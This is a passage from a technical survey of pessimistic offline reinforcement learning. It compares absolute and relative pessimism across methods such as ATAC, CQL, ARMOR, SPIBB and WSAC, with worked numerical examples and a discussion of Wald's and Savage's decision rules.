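Zhu and colleagues' own algorithm, A-Crab, keeps ATAC's L_μ but penalises a weighted average of signed errors, with the weights chosen from a given class to maximise the average's absolute value. It achieves an n^(−1/2) rate without completeness, but the class of weights must include the ratio of the comparator's visit frequencies to those in the data. The learned policy is still guaranteed to do at least as well as μ, up to statistical error, as long as β grows more slowly than √n. In their experiments, combining the signed and squared penalties worked better than using the signed one alone.

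### Where the two objectives part

PSPI's critic minimises f(s₀, π) + β × E(f), and ATAC's minimises L_μ(π, f) + β × E(f). The definitions alone show exactly how the first terms are related. By the definition of the Bellman error δ,

f(s,a) = expected reward + γ × average f(s′,π) + δ(s,a).

Substituting this into L_μ gives

L_μ(π, f) = average f(s,π) − γ × average f(s′,π) − average reward − average δ,

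with every average taken over the data. The state at step t + 1 appears in the first average with weight (1 − γ)γ^(t+1). It also appears as the next state s′ of step t, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, which the factor γ turns into the same number. Every state after the start therefore cancels, leaving (1 − γ)f(s₀,π). The average reward in the data is (1 − γ)J(μ), so

L_μ(π, f) = (1 − γ)f(s₀,π) − (1 − γ)J(μ) − average δ over the data.

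As a check, the identity reduces to known results in two special cases. If f is the true critic, δ is zero and the identity becomes the performance difference lemma. If π is μ, the left side is zero, and f(s₀,μ) − J(μ) equals the average δ divided by 1 − γ, which is the previous section's formula for a critic's overestimate. The identity also follows from combining two general lemmas in Jiang and Xie's survey.

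J(μ) depends on neither π nor f. If the critics fit the data exactly, the last term vanishes as well, and the relative and absolute objectives rank policies in the same order. This is expected, because the data come from μ and so show how much μ earns. The parcel firm's existing route was worth 8 in one scenario and 2 in the other. Ample records of the firm's own deliveries would have ruled out one of these scenarios, unless the radius was large enough to keep both.

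The objectives differ when the critic is only loosely constrained. Suppose we lower all of a critic's estimates by c. The start-state value falls by c, which improves the PSPI critic's objective if the Bellman penalty is small enough. The average δ falls by (1 − γ)c, which exactly offsets the drop in the first term of the identity, so L_μ stays the same. ATAC's critic can therefore lower L_μ only by lowering its estimate of π relative to μ.

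In the previous section's contract example, the behaviour policy's action earns 0.6 on average, and a contract that never appears in the data is known to pay 0.5. The learner must choose one of them, with β = 4. For the recorded action, the absolute critic minimises f + 4(f − 0.6)², which gives f = 0.475. That is below 0.5, so the absolute learner takes the contract and earns 0.1 less than the behaviour policy. For the contract, ATAC's critic minimises 0.5 − f + 4(f − 0.6)², which gives f = 0.725 for the recorded action and a score of 0.5 − 0.725 = −0.225 for the contract. The recorded action scores 0, so ATAC keeps it. ATAC keeps it at every β, but the absolute learner does so only if β is above 5.

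### Imitation at β = 0

At β = 0 the critic is not penalized for contradicting the data, and the game becomes a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies recorded behaviour without using rewards. Suppose in some state μ goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and a candidate policy goes left 90% of the time. A critic with values between 0 and 1 can assign 0 to left and 1 to right. The candidate then averages 0.1 and the recorded actions average 0.3, so the candidate scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If a candidate goes left less often than μ, the critic can reverse the two values. If F is rich enough for the critic to do this in every state, only an exact copy of μ's behaviour scores zero.

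Microsoft's researchers liken ATAC to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. ATAC's actor produces the imitations, and its critic is the discriminator. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show that a large family of imitation methods has a similar structure, in which the learner matches averages of the expert's rewards or action values and an adversary chooses how to measure the difference.

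Raising β restricts the critic, which acts as the discriminator. If the data show that going right earns less than going left, a critic that rates right above left incurs a penalty, and a policy that goes left more often can score above zero. Rewards therefore allow the learner to depart from μ. Absolute pessimism does not fall back on μ at β = 0, because its critic can give every policy the lowest possible value at the start, which leaves no basis for choosing between them.

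### The version with neural networks

For large problems, Cheng and colleagues train neural networks on small random batches of records. Each update adjusts two critics and then the actor. The critics' learning rate is 0.0005, and the actor's is a thousand times smaller. This lets the critics come close to their best response before the policy changes much, as the leader-follower game requires.

After each update, the algorithm projects the critics back into a bounded class by capping the size of the weights in each layer. The cap matters most when β is small. L_μ scales with the critic's values, so without a cap the critic could keep lowering a negative L_μ just by scaling up its values. Cheng and colleagues found the common alternative, penalising large weights, less reliable. They also require the policy to keep a minimum amount of randomness so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor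 solution.

The squared Bellman error needs a substitute too, because its minimum over F is hard to compute with networks. ATAC uses a mixture of two losses with weight w = 0.5:

(1 − w) × [f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π)]² + w × [f(s,a) − r − γf̄(s′,π)]²

Here f̄ is the lower of the estimates from two delayed copies of the critics. Many deep reinforcement-learning methods use only the delayed copies (w = 1). On data from a simulated hopping robot, this made the Bellman error diverge. With w = 0, training was stable but the policies were poor. The w = 0 loss can converge extremely slowly, and it has the bias from random transitions described in the previous section. Weights between 0 and 1 usually did much better.

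The actor trains against only one of the two critics because using the lower of their estimates, as some other methods do, made training oscillate between the critics at small β. This oscillation would have disrupted the imitation behaviour that makes β = 0 safe.

The theory no longer covers the algorithm after these changes. In addition to using the substitute loss, the algorithm trains the actor with Adam, a standard method for training networks that is not guaranteed to keep the optimisation error small here. The evidence for improvement is therefore experimental. In tests on simulated robots, ATAC usually beat the behaviour policy over a wide range of β.

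### A similar critic without the same guarantee

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two years earlier, trains its critic on almost the same quantity. The critic minimises

α × [average f(s,π) − average f(s,a)] + ½ × mean squared Bellman error,

and the bracket is L_μ. A large α does the work of a small β. The purpose was different, however. Kumar and colleagues wanted a lower bound on the policy's own value, and lowering f on the policy's actions is enough to provide one. They added the recorded actions to make the bound less conservative. They prove that, for a large enough α, the critic's average estimate for the policy is below the policy's true value.

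ATAC and CQL also differ in the order in which they optimise the policy and the critic. ATAC chooses the policy that does best under its worst-case critic (a maximum over policies of a minimum over critics). CQL's general form chooses a critic that minimises the objective when the policy responds optimally to it (a minimum over critics of a maximum over policies), then derives its policy from that critic.

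Cheng and colleagues use β = 0 to show why the order of maximization and minimization matters. A policy equal to μ makes the bracket zero for every critic, so the maximum over policies is never below zero. A critic that rates all actions in a state equally achieves zero, so it is optimal for CQL. A policy derived from that critic could take any action, such as always going right in the left-or-right example. ATAC's policy has to do well against every critic, including one that rates this deviation below μ's actions, so it copies μ. CQL also has improvement guarantees, but none covers every β.

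### What the guarantee depends on

ATAC's game is hard to solve. The theory assumes an update rule that keeps the actor's optimisation error small. Cheng and colleagues know of a rule that is provably efficient in time and memory only when the critics are linear and the policies are built from exponentials of those critics' values. With neural networks, the same rule would have to store every past critic. Even at β = 0, the game is harder to solve than ordinary behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to maximise the probability of the recorded actions.

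The behaviour policy must also be in the policy class, because otherwise no candidate is certain to score zero. Suppose human drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and every candidate policy draws its steering angle from a single bell curve. A policy with its curve centred between the two routes steers into the obstacle, and one with a curve wide enough to include both routes often does too. No candidate reproduces the drivers' behaviour, so the highest score in the class may be negative.

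Something similar may have happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with human demonstrations on simulated robotic-hand tasks. ATAC did not match the recorded behaviour, even with a well-tuned β, and neither did any of the other methods they compared. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state, which no policy in the class could imitate.

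## Can the improvement be guaranteed over a policy that did not collect the data?

Improvement over a policy that did not collect the data can be guaranteed if the learner compares the learned policy with that reference policy inside complete models of the world. ATAC measures a policy's improvement by averaging a critic over the recorded states, which the behaviour policy visited. Measuring improvement over a different reference policy would require the states that the reference visits, and the data may contain none of them. A complete model gives a value for every policy, including one that did not collect the data. This matters in robotics, for example, where the data often come from other tasks, so outperforming the policy that collected them would mean little.

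### Comparing two policies in the same world

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximised worst-case improvement over a reference six years before ATAC. They considered problems with few enough states to list, known rewards and uncertain transitions. For each state and action, they estimate the probabilities of the next states, and their uncertainty set contains every model whose probabilities differ from these estimates by at most e(s,a) in total. If the data contain N(s,a) records of a pair, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ when

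e(s,a) = √(2 log(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) / N(s,a)).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 5%, e(s,a) is about 0.22 after 1,000 records. With 12 records or fewer it is above 2, the largest difference possible, so the data rule out nothing about that pair.

The usual way to decide whether a new policy was safe compared its worst case with the reference's best case:

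min over M of J_M(π) ≥ max over M of J_M(π_ref)

The two sides of the comparison can use different models, and Petrik and colleagues show how large the resulting loss can be. In their example, the reference policy takes a slightly inferior action in a state with known transitions, then reaches an uncertain state, where it takes the same action as the optimal policy.

| Policy | Value in the good model | Value in the bad model |
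|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | −10 |
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |

The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the optimal policy, although that policy beats the reference by 1 in both models. The reference would fail the test against itself. Absolute pessimism alone would rank the optimal policy above the reference, since −9 is higher than −10, so the acceptance test is at fault. The relative objective gives the optimal policy a score of 1, and the score would stay the same if the uncertain outcomes were ±1,000.

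Such a test also accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. A learner that maximises the worst-case improvement directly can instead change the reference policy's actions in states where the model is accurate and keep them elsewhere.

### Randomised policies and hard computations

The policy with the best worst-case improvement may have to choose its actions at random. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, there are two possible models and two ways to change the reference:

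| Choice | Value in M1 | Value in M2 | Improvement in M1 | Improvement in M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each action fails to improve on the reference in one of the models, so no deterministic policy can guarantee a gain. Tossing a fair coin between the actions gains 1/2 over the reference on average in both models. Absolute pessimism always chooses action 2, which earns 2 in either model, because any chance of taking action 1 would lower the worst case.

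The relative objective is also much harder to compute. For this kind of uncertainty set, an algorithm can find a policy's lowest value by working backwards, choosing the worst transitions for one state at a time. The lowest difference between two policies' values can't be found one state at a time. Where both policies take the same action, bad transitions lower both values. Which value falls more depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and so on the transitions chosen at other states.

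Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known efficient algorithm. They start from the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. They then construct two policies and a set of possible transitions in which each choice of transitions encodes an assignment. The difference between the policies' values can fall to −2 only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so finding the minimum difference determines whether such an assignment exists. Computing this minimum is therefore NP-hard even for one fixed policy, and so is finding the best policy.

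The difficulty disappears when the transitions for all of the reference policy's actions are known exactly. J_M(π_ref) is then the same in every model, so the relative and absolute objectives coincide, and an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. For the same reason, ATAC's objective reduced to the absolute one when its critics fitted the behaviour policy's data exactly.

Petrik and colleagues turn this special case into an approximate algorithm that sets e(s,a) to zero for the reference's actions and solves the easier problem. They argue that the reference often collected the data, so its transitions are well estimated. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the algorithm has no formal guarantee. If the reference takes every action with some probability, the algorithm sets every error to zero,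 and the learner again trusts its best estimate.

### ARMOR

ARMOR (Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning) extends the relative objective to large problems with too many states to list. The policy again plays against an adversary, but this one picks a model instead of a critic. It can choose any model whose misfit is within α of the lowest.

The misfit is a sum over all the records, but the radius α need not grow with the data. Suppose there are K candidate models. For each one, divide the probability it gives to the recorded transitions by the probability the true model gives them. Averaged over all the datasets the true model could have produced, this ratio is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. The probability that the ratio exceeds K/δ for any of the K models is therefore at most δ.

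With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's log-likelihood on the transitions is therefore within log(K/δ) of the highest. For a million models and δ = 5%, that is about 16.8, regardless of the number of records. Errors in the rewards add a term of the same order. Wrong models, however, fit worse as more records contradict them, so the set shrinks as the data grow.

If α is at least a constant times log(K/δ), the set therefore contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. If the reference is also one of the candidate policies, then π̂ does at least as well as the reference by the first section's argument, because the reference scores zero and no policy's score exceeds its true lead. This holds even if the data cover the reference poorly. Unlike ATAC's guarantee, this one has no sampling-error term. ATAC estimates the lead from a sample of states, whereas ARMOR computes it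 inside each model, as Xie and colleagues note in the first ARMOR paper.

The learned policy may perform worse than the reference policy if the model class contains only an approximation of the true model, or if the policy class contains only an approximation of the reference policy. The gap in performance corresponds to the approximation error.

### A world of five cells

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a row of five cells. The learner starts in the middle and can move left or right. The reward is 0.1 for reaching the left end and 1 for reaching the right end. The behaviour policy always went left, so the data contain nothing about the right side. The reference policy always goes right, which is the better choice, but the learner can't infer this from the data.

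The data are consistent with the true model and also, for example, with a model in which a wall blocks the way right. Ignoring discounting, the values are:

| Policy | True model | Blocked model | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Go right (reference) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner using absolute pessimism goes left and earns 0.1. With relative pessimism, the learner goes right and earns 1, because any policy that sometimes goes left would earn less than the reference in the true model. This learner has no evidence that going right is rewarded, but it copies the reference there because the data can't rule out that the reference makes the better choice.

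### What an uncovered reference costs

Now suppose the wall is real. The data are the same, so relative pessimism still goes right, and it earns nothing. This is no worse than the reference, as guaranteed, but worse than the behaviour policy, which earned 0.1. More data from the behaviour policy would not help, because that policy never goes right. If the behaviour policy had been the reference, the learner would have been guaranteed at least 0.1.

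The general bound has the same weakness. With α set to a constant times log(K/δ), ARMOR's loss against any comparator π satisfies, with high probability,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × [√C(π) + √C(π_ref)] × V/(1 − γ) × √(log(K/δ)/n).

C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the second section, with the models' prediction errors in place of the critics' Bellman errors. The proof starts from the fact that π̂ has a score at least as high as the comparator's:

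J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π) − J(π_ref)] − min over M of [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)].

The right-hand side is how much the comparator's true lead exceeds its worst-case lead. It is at most the worst model's error on π plus its error on the reference, and each error contributes one of the two coverage terms.

If the comparator has a coefficient of 4 and the reference is the behaviour policy, with a coefficient of 1, the bracket is 2 + 1 = 3. If the reference instead has a coefficient of 400, the bracket is 2 + 20 = 22, and the same guarantee requires about 54 times as many records. If the data don't cover the reference at all, its coefficient can be infinite, and only the guarantee against the reference remains.

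The bound can be far too cautious, because it adds the two errors even when they cancel. In the example with outcomes of 10 and −10, both policies' values are uncertain by 20, but the difference between them is known exactly. Petrik and colleagues' bound for their own method also has one term for the comparator and one for the reference.

### Solving the game

These theorems assume that the learner finds the worst model for each policy. If the search stops early, the policy's score is too high and is no longer a lower bound on its lead over the reference, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee then fails. Their practical version trains a neural-network model and two critics against the policy, and simulates the policy and the reference in that model. In the experiments where the reference's actions lay outside the data, the policy added a learned correction to the reference's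 action, so a correction of zero reproduced the reference.

Jiang and Xie consider a related computation for absolute pessimism. They ask whether a loop like PSPI's would find the policy with the best worst case if the worst model for any given policy were available. The straightforward argument guarantees this when the models differ only in their rewards, as they do in RLHF, but not when they also differ in their transitions.

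### Copying the reference where records are scarce

Forbidding changes where the data has few records protects the improvement with less computation. SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than k times, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the reference. Elsewhere it can choose whatever looks best in the model that best fits the data.

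Suppose the reference policy takes three actions in some state with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third has too few records. The new policy keeps the third action at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

The method comes from a compromise between the two goals. Laroche and colleagues would like to maximise a policy's value in the best-fitting model, on condition that it trails the reference by no more than a small amount in any model in the uncertainty set. The condition is a relative worst case, but the quantity they maximise is an ordinary estimate. SPIBB doesn't find the best policy by this criterion, but it searches only among policies whose improvement it can check, and it runs about as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

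J(π_ref) − J(π̂) ≤ 4V/(1 − γ) × √(2 log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)/k) − estimated improvement.

This bound is very loose in practice. Laroche and colleagues test SPIBB on a grid with 25 cells and four actions, where the reference earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 5%, the first term is about 128 at k = 20. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records per pair. Yet in the experiments with k = 20, even the worst 1% of runs did at least as well as the reference on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the reference on average, but fairly often produced catastrophic policies.

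An absolutely pessimistic method did even worse on the grid. It learned to stay in the middle, where there was the most data, instead of going to the goal.

SPIBB's theory assumes that the reference policy collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 runs or fewer. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) consider data from people whose policy nobody wrote down. They estimate that policy from how often each action occurs in each state, and prove that this adds an error proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded runs.

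### Weak, strong and robust improvement

The ARMOR papers distinguish weak, strong and robust policy improvement. An algorithm guarantees policy improvement if any shortfall against a reference policy vanishes as the data grow. The improvement is weak if the reference must be the behaviour policy, and strong if it can be any policy in the class, even one that did not collect the data. Either kind is also robust if it holds across a known range of hyperparameter settings, as ATAC's does.

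| Method | Guaranteed improvement | Robust? | Guarantee against other well-covered policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism with critics | Weak | No | Yes |
| Behaviour regularisation, including SPIBB | Weak | Yes | Hard to prove |
| ATAC | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| ARMOR | Strong | Yes | Yes, if the data cover the reference |

Behaviour regularisation discourages or forbids departures from the behaviour policy. It is robust because a strong enough restriction makes the learner imitate that policy. For example, SPIBB copies the reference everywhere if the threshold k is very high. For the same reason, it is difficult to prove that these methods find the best policy the data cover.

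Petrik and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on which policy collected the data, and in one of their experiments a random policy collected it. Their exact objective therefore already satisfied the strong definition for problems with few enough states to list, although Bhardwaj and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier robust guarantees applied only to the behaviour policy. ARMOR's contribution was a proof for general classes of models, together with a bound against other policies.

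### Adding a safety constraint

An improvement in reward may be unacceptable if it comes with more accidents. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a cost as well as a reward. Their algorithm, WSAC, uses ATAC's measure of the lead, L_μ, with A-Crab's weighted signed errors. One critic, f_r, underestimates the policy's lead in reward over the behaviour policy, and another, f_c, overestimates its excess cost. The policy maximises

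L_μ(π, f_r) − λ × max(L_μ(π, f_c), 0).

The penalty applies only if the policy looks more costly than the behaviour policy. With unlimited data and a class of critics that contains the true ones, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0, and its excess cost is at most 1/λ. This is because the behaviour policy scores zero, so the learned policy's score can't be negative. Its estimated excess cost, multiplied by λ, is therefore at most its estimated lead in reward. Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that no lead can exceed 1, so the excess cost is at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, that is 0.01 on a scale where costs run from −1 to 1.

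A common alternative adjusts λ during training, which requires accurate cost estimates for every policy the algorithm tries. Existing proofs for that approach assume the data cover all policies, including dangerous ones. WSAC fixes λ in advance and needs the data to cover only the policy it competes with.

The theorems for WSAC are narrower than ARMOR's, although Wei and colleagues describe WSAC as able to improve on any reference policy. If the reference isn't the behaviour policy, the data must cover it, and the proof sets β = 2. The guarantee for a range of β applies only to the behaviour policy, so WSAC's robust improvement is weak in the sense defined above. WSAC uses critics instead of a model, so it can't simulate the reference where the data don't cover it.

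Of seven methods tested on four simulated control tasks, only WSAC stayed within the cost limit on all four. Its average reward was 0.41, about the same as the 0.42 from imitating the data. The method with the highest average reward, 0.52, exceeded the cost limit on three tasks.

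## Is one of the two goals better, and when does the relative one stand still?

Neither goal is better in general, because absolute and relative pessimism guarantee different things and each by definition gives the best guarantee of its own kind. Relative pessimism stands still, meaning it guarantees no gain over the reference policy, whenever no other policy beats the reference in every model in the uncertainty set. This is true of many reference policies, including any policy that absolute pessimism selects.

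### Three benchmarks

A third criterion, minimax regret, helps to show where the two goals differ. A policy's regret in a model M is how far it falls short of the best policy for that model, π*_M:

regret of π in M = J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π)

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. All three criteria then maximise the same expression,

min over M of [J_M(π) − b(M)],

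with different benchmarks b(M). The benchmark is 0 for absolute pessimism, J_M(π_ref) for relative pessimism and J_M(π*_M) for minimax regret.

If the set contains only one model, the benchmark is a constant, so all three criteria choose the best policy for that model. A learner that can experiment may eventually narrow the set to one model by trying the actions it is unsure about, but an offline learner may never do so. While several models remain, the benchmark affects which one is the worst case.

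The parcel firm's best option is B (worth 9) if the bridge is clear (M1) and C (worth 4) if it is congested (M2). B's regret is 0 in M1 and 1 in M2, and C's is 5 in M1 and 0 in M2. If the firm picks B with probability p and C otherwise, its average regret is 5(1 − p) in M1 and p in M2. The firm minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at p = 5/6.

| Criterion | Choice | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference | Worst-case regret |
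|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism | C | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| Relative pessimism | B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | B with probability 5/6, otherwise C | 3 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Each choice is the best in its own column. In the first ARMOR paper, Xie and colleagues therefore call value and regret incomparable as goals, and say the choice between maximising worst-case value and minimising worst-case regret should depend on which guarantee one wants.

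A small worst-case regret limits how much worse a policy can be than the reference, which represents current practice. The best policy for each model is at least as good as the reference, so a policy can't fall short of the reference by more than its own regret. A policy that minimizes worst-case regret can still do worse than the reference, though. Suppose the reference earns 5 in both of two models, and an alternative earns 4 in the first and 10 in the second. Minimax regret picks the alternative with probability 5/6, so it earns 5/6 less than the reference in the first model. Both kinds of pessimism keep the reference.

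### Wald's rule and Savage's

Maximising worst-case value goes back to Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, he treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem in a 1939 paper, and defined minimax decision rules, which make the largest expected loss as small as possible. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald proved that such rules exist under weak conditions, using theorems about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the loss is the negative of the decision maker's reward, Wald's rule is absolute pessimism.

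In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed measuring how far an act falls short of the best possible in each state of the world. People now call this shortfall regret, a word Savage avoided because he found it too emotional. In the 1972 revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage reports that Wald always wrote the rule in terms of negative income. But Wald considered problems typical when the best act earns zero in every state, and in those problems the two rules coincide.

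Savage considered the negative-income version untenable, and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1. Using the old one yields 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. Under Wald's rule, one buys a new ladder, which guarantees −1. Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and misses one defective ladder in a hundred. Following the test yields 1 if the old ladder is sound, but 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09 on average if it is defective. This is below −1, so under Wald's rule one buys a new ladder whatever the test shows. The largest regret from following the test is 0.09, whereas always buying has a regret of 2 if the old ladder is sound, so under minimax regret one follows the test almost always.

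The example is a weaker objection to absolute pessimism in offline learning, because the learner builds its uncertainty set after seeing the data. If the ladder passes, the data have probability 1 under the "sound" model and 0.01 under the "defective" one, so their log-likelihoods differ by about 4.6. If the set's radius is below 4.6, it excludes the "defective" model, and the absolute learner uses the old ladder.

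Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody takes can change the choice among the others, a defect that Savage credits Herman Chernoff with pointing out. Suppose the parcel firm must pick one option without mixing. It picks B, whose worst regret is 1. Now add a fourth option, worth 0 in M1 and 9 in M2. The best possible value in M2 rises to 9, so the worst regrets become 6 for B, 5 for C and 9 for the new option, and the firm switches from B to C. Savage compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and asks for duck instead of chicken. Absolute pessimism and relative pessimism with a fixed reference both avoid this problem, because a policy's score under either one doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

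All three criteria also ignore how plausible each model is. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He expected his readers to think this very unlikely, yet under minimax regret they would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. He defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest possible regret is small, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

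### Does regret favour pessimism at all?

In one simple setting, optimistic learners have nearly the same worst-case regret as pessimistic ones. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a single choice among k actions, where the data contain nᵢ noisy rewards for action i. Their learners pick the action with the highest

average reward of action i + α/√nᵢ.

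A learner with negative α is pessimistic and penalises rarely tried actions. With positive α it is optimistic and favours them, and with α = 0 it is greedy and picks the action with the highest average. Regret here means the shortfall from the best action in the true problem, averaged over the datasets that problem could produce.

Let n_min be the number of times the least-tried action was tried. Xiao and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min in some problem. They also prove that for any α within the usual confidence range, positive or negative, regret never exceeds 12√(log(k/δ)/n_min), where δ is a small number that depends on k and n_min. The two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, so all these learners are nearly optimal in the worst case.

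This is because the least-tried action may be excellent, in which case a pessimist misses it, or terrible, in which case an optimist picks it. In the 1,000-action example, pessimism did better because the action with 10,000 trials was good. If that action had an average reward of 0.1 and the others 0.9, the pessimist would still have chosen it and averaged 0.8 less than with any other action.

Pessimism still does better than optimism in most problems, though not in the worst case. To do well, pessimism needs only one good action with many trials, whereas optimism needs a good action such that every worse action has many trials. Xiao and colleagues compare regret bounds for the two when m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited trials and the rest have one each. The bound for pessimism is lower with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!, which is 50% for two actions with m = 1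 and 99.6% for ten actions with m = 5. In simulations of actual regret, the share of problems in which pessimism did best also approached 100% as k grew.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no method can come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem, even when compared only with methods that are nearly optimal in the worst case. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, each with two actions. A learner biased towards action 1 does better in one problem, a learner biased towards action 2 does better in the other, and no single learner can match both. They conclude that any algorithm that does well in one environment suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" in another, but "larger" here refers to a ratio. In their construction with 400 trials of each action and true averages of 1 and 0, a greedy learner picks the wrong action with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, and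 the ratio is huge because the biased learner's error is even smaller.

To distinguish the methods, Xiao and colleagues divide each problem's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. On this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, and the greedy and optimistic learners can be far worse. But the argument is nearly circular, because the measure divides regret by roughly the uncertainty about the best action's value, which already limits a pessimist's loss. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as only a characterisation of pessimism.

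Xiao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Buckman and colleagues and to Jin and colleagues, who had argued that pessimism is an optimal choice. Xie and colleagues object that Xiao and colleagues judge the learners on regret, though the learners are optimistic or pessimistic about value and were not designed to minimize regret.

The objection is only partly convincing. The guarantees for absolute pessimism also bound the shortfall from a good comparator, and this shortfall is the regret when the comparator is the best policy. Researchers who favoured pessimism were therefore already using the same measure. In addition, one of the three learners, the greedy one, does minimise worst-case regret in the simplest case. Suppose two actions have values in separate intervals, from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂. The worst regret is u₂ − l₁ for action 1 and u₁ − l₂ for action 2. The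 first is smaller exactly when l₁ + u₁ > l₂ + u₂, that is, when action 1 has the higher midpoint. The greedy learner also picks the action with the higher midpoint if each interval is centred on the action's average reward.

### When relative pessimism cannot improve a policy

Relative pessimism can start from any reference, but Xie and colleagues prove that it doesn't work as a way to upgrade the output of other algorithms, or its own output through repeated runs. If it did, they point out, the result would eventually be the best policy that any offline algorithm could learn.

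Call a policy a fixed point if no policy has a positive worst-case improvement over it. When a fixed point is the reference, keeping it is one of the optimal answers. The fixed-point lemma concerns any subset S of the uncertainty set and any function ψ that assigns a number to each model in S. If a policy π₀ maximises

min over M in S of [J_M(π) + ψ(M)],

then π₀ is a fixed point.

To prove this, suppose some policy π′ beats π₀ by at least c > 0 in every model in the uncertainty set. S is a subset of the uncertainty set, so J_M(π′) + ψ(M) is at least c higher than J_M(π₀) + ψ(M) for every M in S. The minimum over S is then at least c higher for π′ than for π₀. But π₀ has the highest minimum of any policy, so π′ cannot exist.

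Conversely, any fixed point π₀ maximises the expression when S is the whole uncertainty set and ψ(M) = −J_M(π₀).

Different choices of S and ψ show how many policies are fixed points:

- With ψ(M) = 0 and the whole set, the lemma covers the output of absolute pessimism.
- With ψ(M) = −J_M(π_ref), it covers the output of relative pessimism for any reference, so a second run adds nothing.
- With ψ(M) = −J_M(π*_M), it covers the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.
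- If S contains a single model, it covers the best policy for that model, however far-fetched the model is. This includes the optimistic policy, which aims for the highest value found in any model in the set.

In the parcel example, every mixture of B and C is a fixed point, because more B lowers the value in M2 and more C lowers it in M1. Starting from the existing route, relative pessimism moves to B, and a second run stays there. Starting from C, it stays at C, even though B earns 9 in the real world and C earns 4. The firm can therefore get any mixture of B and C by choosing it as the reference.

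Von Neumann's minimax theorem also helps explain why fixed points are so common. If the set of models is finite and the learner may mix policies at random, the theorem implies that a policy is a fixed point exactly when it has the highest average value under some assignment of probabilities to the models. The learner can therefore guarantee an improvement on a reference policy only if no such assignment makes the reference the best choice. In the parcel example, a firm that gives M1 a probability of 1/6 is indifferent between B and C, since B is then worth 9/6 + 15/6 = 4, the same as C. No assignment makes the existing route the best choice, because B is better in both models.

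A fixed point can still be a needlessly bad choice. Suppose the reference in Savage's example is to use the old ladder without testing it. Following the test gains 8.91 on average if the ladder is defective and changes nothing if it is sound. Its worst-case improvement is 0, the same as for ignoring the test, so the two tie under relative pessimism. Savage breaks such ties with the principle of admissibility, which rules out an act if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. A learner can apply the same rule without weakening its guarantee relative to the reference.

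### The cost of a poor reference

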